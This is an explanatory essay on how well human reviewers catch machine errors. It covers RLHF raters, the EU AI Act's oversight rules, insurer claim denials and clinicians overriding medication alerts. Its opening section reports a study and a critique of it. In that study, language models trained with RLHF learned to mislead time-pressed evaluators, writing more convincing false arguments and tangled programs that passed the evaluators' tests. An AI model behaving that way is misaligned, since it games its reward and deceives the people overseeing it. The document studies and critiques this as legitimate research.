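| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

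Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The last column, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first setup, evaluators caught 34.9% of these errors after training, down from 59.0% before, and their overall accuracy fell below chance.

Evaluators made more errors after RLHF even though they tried about as hard. They used the full three minutes on story answers both before and after RLHF. On programs they spent slightly longer afterwards, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators did worse, with error rates rising for 71% and 76% of them in the two question-answering setups and for nine of the ten programmers.

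After RLHF, the models' errors were harder to spot. Before it, an argument for a wrong answer might contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. The programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which many of the wrong programs passed. In one example, evaluators found the fault in the earlier model's tidier program, which passed 58.3% of the full APPS tests. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of them, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

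As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on R*, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and the models misled people far less often. This supports the view that the problem came mainly from a flawed reward rather than from optimisation itself.

The experiment provides less evidence about hurried raters than its time limits suggest. The time limit applied to the people who assessed the finished models, and nobody trained a model on their three-minute verdicts. The judgements used to train the first reward model came from people who could take as long as they liked. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary their evaluators' ability, so the results can't show how much a slower or more expert group would have caught.

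### What the reward model could see

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the question-answering results. They examined the code and found that the model had little chance of answering correctly. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but were cut to fewer than 500 for training. By the critics' estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the story.

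When the critics reran the training, the model learned to answer about 98% of questions with the same letter. They then corrected the Chatbot Arena setup by giving both systems the full stories, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and prompting it to reason step by step. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original failure, but the choice of model or prompt mattered too.

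Chandna and colleagues reran only this setup and did not repeat the human study. Their corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those errors a person given three minutes would catch. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the experiment exaggerates the effect of that incentive in ordinary RLHF.

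*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on full documents as the largest laboratories might. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

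That defence is only partly convincing. Three minutes is a tenth to a fifth of the time it takes to read one of these stories, so a real rater would miss a lot. But a rater can look up a suspicious quotation, while the reward model couldn't look up anything. The question-answering figures are best read as showing what happens when nothing in training can check the facts, so they are a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF weakens review.

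The programming result looks more reliable because its reward was modelled on what evaluators actually did, but it also has flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. The critics nevertheless write on LessWrong that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. Among ten students, approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points, which is probably the paper's best evidence that training against hurried checking can make hurried checking worse.

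*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides similar evidence using a different method. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Rating work in practice

The experiment's three-minute limit also occurs in real work. In 2023 Bloomberg reported on contractors who checked answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard. According to the report, as quoted in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*, deadlines could be as short as three minutes, the instructions were convoluted, and people without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are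 underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that pay started at $14 an hour.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked under better conditions than these. They received $1.50 for each story judgement, or $3 if it was correct, so at 20 judgements an hour they would earn $30 to $60. They had the source in front of them and judged one kind of question. But three minutes was only the shortest deadline in the Bloomberg documents, and many tasks may have allowed more.

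Raters haven't always been able to decline work they didn't understand. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes a December 2024 change to the guidelines at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that evaluates answers for Google. Earlier guidelines had told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise for it, for example in coding or maths. The new ones told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. One contractor replied that they had thought skipping was meant to pass the task to "someone better".

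Google replied, according to Engadget, that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. If so, these ratings weren't used to train a reward model in the way described above, but they could still mislead the developer. Someone who knows no medicine can tell whether an answer about a dose is clear and well laid out, but not whether the dose is safe. If enough ratings come from such people, a new version can score higher because it reads better, giving the false impression of progress that Wen and colleagues warn about.

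The workforce is large and its jobs are insecure. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate from someone who works with the raters that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products said they had lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Workers alleged that this was part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the workers' complaints.

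The sociologist Antonio Casilli says in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that platform workers mostly train themselves, unpaid. The same article cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week on platforms, with about a third of those hours unpaid. Workers who aren't paid to prepare have a reason to keep their preparation short, regardless of their instructions.

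### Checking the raters

Companies review their raters' work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on OpenAI projects, which can include more than 10,000 people. It reports that some contractors check others' submissions for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation or very fast completion. These reviewers are also barred from using AI, including translation tools and the writing assistant Grammarly. They may not use AI-detection software either, because the guidance calls it unreliable. Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit such AI use and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

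These signs can expose copied work, but they don't show whether a verdict is right. A slow rater who writes in their own words can still approve a false answer. One contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox about choosing at random without paying attention, or deliberately picking the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. That doubt is reasonable as long as few raters do this. If one rater in ten always chose against their own judgement in the earlier example, raters as a group would still choose the better answer 74% of the time.

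Raters who secretly ask a chatbot may do more damage than those who guess. Many will use the same few models, so they will tend to make the same errors, which the reward model will learn as human preferences. This gives companies a good reason for the ban, but the ban also rules out the kind of help that, in Saunders and colleagues' study, made labellers better at finding flaws. A company could instead supply a tested critic and record when raters use it.

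### From crowd workers to specialists

Developers have responded to harder tasks by hiring people who know the subject. In 2024 The Christian Science Monitor reported on academics who worked on Google's Gemini through about 90 outside contractors. It quoted a source who said recruiters were desperate for labour because the work burned people out. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 start-ups were paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

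OpenAI's Stagecraft project shows how the rater's work has changed. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) says that OpenAI and the data-labelling company Handshake AI are paying 3,000 to 4,000 specialists at least $50 an hour. Their fields include soil science, music composition and commercial flying. The specialists invent a realistic assignment from their occupation and define what a finished piece of work should contain, rather than only comparing two answers. Handshake reviews each submission twice and OpenAI reviews it a third time before using it for training.

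Three reviews per item suggest a larger review budget than a three-minute audit, but we can't infer from the number of reviews how many minutes anyone spends. Little public evidence exists on how much time specialists get for each item. Their tasks are clearly harder, so they might be no less hurried even with a longer limit. In the CriticGPT study, about 50 minutes per item was often too short.

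Expert raters may still be tired when they work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who do this work on top of a full-time job.

Developers have a financial reason to keep reviews short. At $14 an hour, a three-minute rating costs 70 cents in wages, so the $50 that buys an hour of a specialist's time would buy about 71 ratings. If raters make independent mistakes, the 71 ratings may well be the better purchase, because the mistakes largely cancel out. If nearly all the raters fall for the same plausible error, the developer learns more from the specialist, provided the specialist has the full hour to review.

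### How much training still depends on human ratings

Paid ratings are no longer the only source of feedback for training. An AI judge can compare answers against written principles, and software can check a mathematical result or run a program's tests. A thorough automatic check keeps the rater's weaknesses out of the training signal, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing every test. The major developers don't appear to publish how they divide training between automatic checks, AI feedback and human ratings, so outsiders can't calculate the share that still comes from people. They can't infer it from the number of raters either, because some raters produce measurements rather than training data, and others write tasks that an automatic system later grades.

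The leading companies still use human raters. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. Anthropic has confirmed that it uses human review for the same purpose, according to *Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026). The OpenAI contractors number in the hundreds, and their tasks include judging whether ChatGPT flatters its users or presents itself as too human.

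Nobody has an answer key for these qualities. Experts with unlimited time might disagree about where politeness turns into flattery, so even R* is hard to specify. Hurried raters are also poorly placed to catch flattery, because it is one reason people approve flawed answers.

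## The human reviewer required by law

Lawmakers are more concerned with the people who check a system once an organisation is using it, such as a recruiter looking at a ranked list of applicants, than with the paid raters who judge a model's answers for its developer. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, has the most detailed rules on what this person must be able to do. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers.

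The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is about the provider. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
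- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

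Like the expert evaluator, this reviewer is chosen, trained and entitled to say no. But neither article requires that judging be the reviewer's main task, or that the reviewer have enough time for each item.

### Which duties apply now

As of early December 2026, organisations don't have to comply with either article. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both in July 2026, a few days before they were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit.

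| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training in AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as hiring, credit and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The training duty used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the new text, organisations must "support the development" of that knowledge but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

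The oversight duties will not apply to many older systems even after 2027. The Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although providers and public authorities must bring systems intended for the authorities' use into line by August 2030. A system's age is judged by when the provider first sold that type and model. A private bank could buy a credit-scoring product in 2029 and owe neither duty if the same model was on sale before December 2027 and its design has stayed the same.

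The Omnibus moves AI in machinery to a separate machinery law and requires the Commission to copy the design requirements, including those of Article 14, into that law by August 2028. Manufacturers will then have to build machines that a person can oversee. But Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to copy, so this change does not by itself oblige a factory to assign a competent person to oversee them.

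Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act, so these standards could make "effectively overseen" testable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

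Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" because their main effect was delay. That description is fair for human oversight, since the Omnibus moved the dates but did not change the wording of Article 14 or of the deployer's duty to assign competent people.

### No minutes, no caseload, no catch rate

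Neither article sets a minimum review time, a maximum number of cases per person or a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks", and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. In the invented example from the first section, one operator skimmed 2,000 outputs a day at 14.4 seconds each. A deployer could give that job to a well-trained employee with full authority to override the system. A regulator might conclude that this person lacked "the necessary support", but neither article defines how much support is necessary.

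Any fixed minimum review time would be too short for some cases and wasteful for others, because a loan application and a robot on an assembly line need different amounts of checking. But legislators could have required each deployer to set its own minimum and show how many errors reviewers catch at that speed. The Commission could still ask for this in the guidelines that the Omnibus requires it to write on applying both articles.

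Without such a figure, compliance can easily become paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever caught an error.

The duty concerning automation bias is weak for a different reason. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but people can know about a bias without being able to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of that context, including the length of the queue. Article 14 also mentions only excessive trust, although reviewers who distrust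 a good system and overturn its correct decisions cause harm too.

The Act comes closest to setting a number in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule on the grounds that a second check is disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most damage.

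How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, gives an equation for the chance that one system introduces a flaw and another fails to catch it. The same arithmetic applies to two reviewers who check the same match:

chance that both miss an error = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance.

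The covariance is positive when errors that fool one reviewer also tend to fool the other. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. But if the 20% are lookalikes who would fool anybody, the covariance is 16 percentage points and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. The word "separately" in the Act should stop one reviewer from copying the other, but both can still start with the same machine's suggestion.

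### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

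The word "solely" creates an incentive to add a person who does very little. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines under which a token gesture does not count and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a bank employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. Still, the GDPR sets no minimum review time either, even when an applicant asks for human intervention.

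### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies depend on an ability people have not been shown to have. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. All of them relied on a person to notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes, but the experiments he reviewed suggested that people do this badly.

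Green also claims that such rules can do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm more easily if it can point to an official who has the final word, and that official can take the blame when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note the irony that organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to decide better than their own experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. Experts who judge worse than the system on average can still notice some of its errors, but someone has to show that they do, and Green puts that burden on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and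 present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They cite studies in which operators did find automation errors, and others that identified what helps them. In one promising design, the system proposes a set of possible answers for each case, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the right one. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. This combination was more accurate for certain tasks, but its weakness is that nobody reviews the decision when the only answer in the set is wrong.

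Much of the disagreement depends on why reviewers fail. If they fail because they have ten seconds and a target to meet, a better-written duty could help a lot. If they couldn't recognise the error even with an hour to spare, more time and clearer duties won't help, and Green is right to ask whether to use the system at all. His proposal is also compatible with the reply, because a legislator who wanted better-specified duties would need the same measurements that Green wants agencies to produce.

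### What effective oversight would need

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet.

- **Causal power.** The person can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test, and so does an office that ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the system and the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
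- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job fails this condition, whoever holds it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk.

The AI Act covers the first two conditions fairly well by requiring that reviewers be able to override and stop a system, and that they have understanding, competence and training. It does much less about self-control, since knowing about automation bias doesn't relieve the fatigue or boredom of a long shift. It doesn't explicitly address intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work would make good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers can't rule out overseers with conflicting interests. An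 employer creates such a conflict by tying a reviewer's bonus to clearing the queue.

These conditions are hard to inspect directly. An auditor can't look up whether someone has fitting intentions, for example. Ghanem therefore pairs seven requirements with things an organisation can record.

| Requirement | What must hold | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without the machine | Share of planted errors caught unaided |
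| Time | The time available exceeds what a competent reviewer needs | Median review time and length of the queue |
| Information | Evidence and the machine's uncertainty are on hand | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement first | The reviewer records a view before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record, and rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | The reviewer regularly meets errors | Catch rate over time, and overrides compared with the machine's known error rate |
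| Independence | The reviewer is outside the team that builds or runs the model | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt | A tested way to stop the system exists | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Comparing a reviewer's override rate with the system's error rate is probably the easiest of these tests to apply. If a system is known to be wrong in 3% of cases and a reviewer has approved 5,000 in a row, that person isn't reviewing them. But an override rate of 3% doesn't show that the review works, because the reviewer may be overriding the wrong cases.

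Ghanem also proposes a ratio that shows whether a reviewer shares the machine's blind spots. It divides the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's errors by their miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. A reviewer who misses 30% of the first kind and 15% of the second has a ratio of 2, which suggests that they are especially likely to miss the machine's errors. This would be worrying even if their overall catch rate looked good.

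If there isn't enough time for proper review, Ghanem would stop requiring approval of each item. The system would act alone within fixed limits, on decisions that the organisation can reverse, and people would check a sample afterwards. He predicts that at high volume this would catch more errors than requiring approval of everything, but this is a hypothesis, and his paper reports no experiment. The invented example in the first section gives a reason to doubt it, because skimming everything caught more errors than carefully checking a random sample. The prediction is more plausible if software picks the sample, or if fixing the cause of one error prevents hundreds of others. Even then, reversing a decision later may do little for someone who was refused a loan or whose tumour was missed.

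### 1.2 seconds per claim

A case from American health insurance shows how reviewers required by law can end up signing decisions they haven't examined. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, March 2023) describes a process at the insurer Cigna called PXDX, in which software checks whether the company accepts a test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. When the software found a mismatch, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees.

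Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The average covers only denials made through this process. Doctors submitted them in batches, so it doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

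Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it matched codes for common, low-cost procedures, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. It also said that the review did not deny anyone care because it happened after treatment. The timing is relevant, but a patient whose claim is refused may still have to pay the bill. And if matching codes requires no medical judgement, the doctor's signature only makes it appear that someone exercised it.

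These doctors had causal power, one of the four conditions, since they could have refused to sign. They lacked another, epistemic access, because they didn't have the patient's history in front of them. Ghanem's measure of review time or a log of when the doctors opened and submitted each batch would have shown the problem immediately, but a list of their qualifications would not have shown it.

Patients filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

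State legislators have since defined the doctor's task in more detail. Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Arizona passed a law in 2025 requiring an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

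Both laws improve on a bare requirement for a doctor's review, because a doctor who never opened the file would clearly break them. But neither sets a minimum review time. Signing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one doctor's working time. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the same two months.

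## Clinicians answering medication alerts and reminders

Unlike the Cigna doctors, clinicians who prescribe drugs usually know the patient and have the record open, but they too spend only seconds on much of what their software shows them.

An alert in an electronic health record is a message that appears when an order, a diagnosis or a date matches a rule. Drug alerts appear when, for example, a clinician prescribes two medicines that interact, or a medicine to which the patient has a recorded allergy. Reminders prompt routine care, such as a flu vaccine or a blood test for someone with diabetes. Some alerts sit beside the order, while "interruptive" ones pop up and require a click. Most alerts that researchers have studied use fixed rules and no machine learning.

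A drug alert sends a suspect prescription back to the clinician who wrote it for a decision. The clinician can accept the alert, which usually means cancelling the new drug or stopping the one it interacts with, or override it and go ahead with the prescription. Overriding lets an error through if the order is dangerous, but is the right decision if the warning is pointless.

Staff spend very little time on each alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large academic health system where interruptive alerts for inpatients fired 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time, an average of 4.8 seconds each.

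### Why an override is often correct

The software applies a general rule, but a clinician may override an alert because the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians most often gave this reason or said they would monitor the patient. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 firings of a blood-pressure alert, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement. Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

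In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, expert raters judged 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. Raters within a study agreed closely, so the wide range probably comes from differences between studies in the alerts and in what counted as a good reason to override.

Slight and colleagues (2013) found in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* that primary care clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If that rate held for all overrides, clinicians wrongly overrode about 19% of all alerts. If every acceptance was also right, a rough estimate is that clinicians caught two thirds of the prescriptions that needed changing. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the true figure could be higher, but any unnecessary acceptances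 would lower it.

*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that US clinicians overrode 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, and that 5.5 million of these overrides were inappropriate and led to about 196,600 adverse drug events. On those figures, about one override in ten was a mistake, and about one mistake in 28 led to harm.

Override rates have stayed high for two decades. A 2006 review put them between 49% and 96%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), hospital doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026), which covers many kinds of alerts, reports that clinicians acted on 14.65% of them. These studies define acceptance differently and cover different alerts, so they can't show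 a trend in clinicians' attention.

### Two explanations, tested on 1.6 million alerts

Many researchers blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but the term covers two mechanisms. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort in time and stop separating useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which a warning loses its effect because people have seen it so often. A hospital should address overload by removing uninformative alerts or simplifying the work, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

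Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on records from a network of community health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, its 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician received 4,227 reminders a year, or about three per visit, and accepted 19.4% of them. The median acceptance rate for drug alerts was 0.0%, which left little room for a further fall, so the useful results come mainly from the reminders.

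For the overload hypothesis, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another. They found that:

- acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%)
- acceptance was 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats
- the number of visits a year made no detectable difference, and neither did the number of patients.

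The percentages are relative. If one clinician accepts 19.4% of reminders, we would expect a similar clinician who gets one more reminder per visit to accept about 13.6%.

A repeat was an alert the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. The researchers used them as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because nobody could read more than a million alerts to judge which were useful. This seems reasonable for drug alerts, since a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs learns little from the same warning at the next renewal. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats, compared with 87.9% for reminders.

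To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, and the drop probably came from patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the other three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders are too few to rule out a gradual loss of attention. These clinicians were also already receiving thousands of other reminders, so a new one may not have seemed new for long.

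### What a comparison between clinicians can't show

Ancker and colleagues didn't add reminders to visits, and clinicians who received more reminders differed in other ways. The 30% figure therefore doesn't mean that adding one reminder to a clinician's visits would cut acceptance by 30%.

In an invented example, one clinician receives two useful reminders per visit and accepts 30% of them. A second receives the same two plus two useless ones, accepts 30% of the useful reminders and correctly ignores the others, for an overall acceptance rate of 15%. The rate falls by about 29% for each extra reminder, almost exactly what the study found, even though both clinicians are equally attentive to the useful reminders.

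Overriding reminders could also cause clinicians to receive more of them, and more repeats, if giving a vaccine stops its reminder from coming back. Differences between patients also matter, because those with several illnesses trigger more reminders and leave less time to deal with each. The analysis adjusted for the average number of conditions among a clinician's patients, but that average is a crude measure of how demanding a visit is.

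In the same study, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, with acceptance almost doubling for each additional drug alert. Overload should have lowered acceptance, and Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines, explains the increase. If an unmeasured factor can produce an increase that large, it could also account for some of the 30% drop.

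The finding that visits made no difference is also easy to overread, because the researchers counted visits per year, which is a poor measure of pace. A part-time doctor who sees six patients an hour can have fewer visits a year than a full-time colleague who sees three. The records had no information on time pressure, interruptions from other people or multitasking.

Other research on general practice doesn't fill this gap. Fletcher, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Workload and workflow implications*, reviewed 87 studies of decision-support software and found that most reported clinicians' impressions of how long consultations took, not measured times. The two can differ. About half the users of one child-health system said it slowed their clinic down, although informal timing at one site had found no significant delay.

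### Whether responses fade

Studies that follow clinicians over time give desensitisation more support than Ancker and colleagues found. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) tracked 178 physicians whose software suggested patients for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7% with each successive time period but was still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. Referrals to the trial fell faster than responses, according to Health Data Management's *Study*. Some physicians may have kept responding without taking the alerts seriously, and others may have run out of suitable patients.

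A more recent recruitment trial had a weaker response from the start. In *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026), 216 clinicians received 1,191 alerts about a heart-failure trial and enrolled 23 of 145 eligible patients. On days when they saw one of these alerts, they also received a median of 28 unrelated ones. The patients who enrolled had triggered a median of only two alerts beforehand, so repeating the alert many times probably achieved little.

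Wang and colleagues studied whether physicians at a Singapore hospital campus responded to one alert out of habit. The alert prompted them to check whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, which can cause infection if left in too long. Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians received it 66,049 times. They dismissed it 91.2% of the time, and in 72.5% of all cases they did so within three seconds. The average handling time fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

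The researchers gave each physician a habit score, which they updated after every alert:

new score = old score + *α* × (*a* − old score).

Here *a* is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets how fast habits form. With *α* at 0.1 and a starting score of zero, ten dismissals in a row bring the score to 0.65, and one proper answer then lowers it to 0.59. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert. The comparison was within each physician, so the association doesn't simply reflect some physicians always dismissing more alerts than others.

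Even so, past dismissals could predict later ones because the same situation persisted, rather than because of habit. A dismissed alert came back every time the physician reopened the record, and the average patient triggered more than 30 alerts. A physician who had read an alert in the morning and was leaving the decision to a colleague had no reason to read it again in the afternoon. The study does show that a physician in this position gives the alert almost no time, and so could easily miss a change in the patient's condition.

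At a hospital in Seoul, doctors' responses to alerts also declined after a delay. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analysed 2.7 million drug alerts sent to 993 doctors, who overrode 61.9% of them. The software displayed each alert under the prescription line, without interrupting the doctor. Overrides began to rise after about a year, and the rate averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. It rose more among doctors who received more alerts. The number of alerts increased at about the same time, so the rise fits overload as well as desensitisation.

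Clinicians don't always become less responsive to alerts over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) concerns a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no downward trend. They accepted 96% of the alerts for patients who had not taken a painkiller of this type before, and 40% for patients who had. The alert was rare, with 2,361 instances in about five years, and clinicians seem to have heeded it when the information was new to them.

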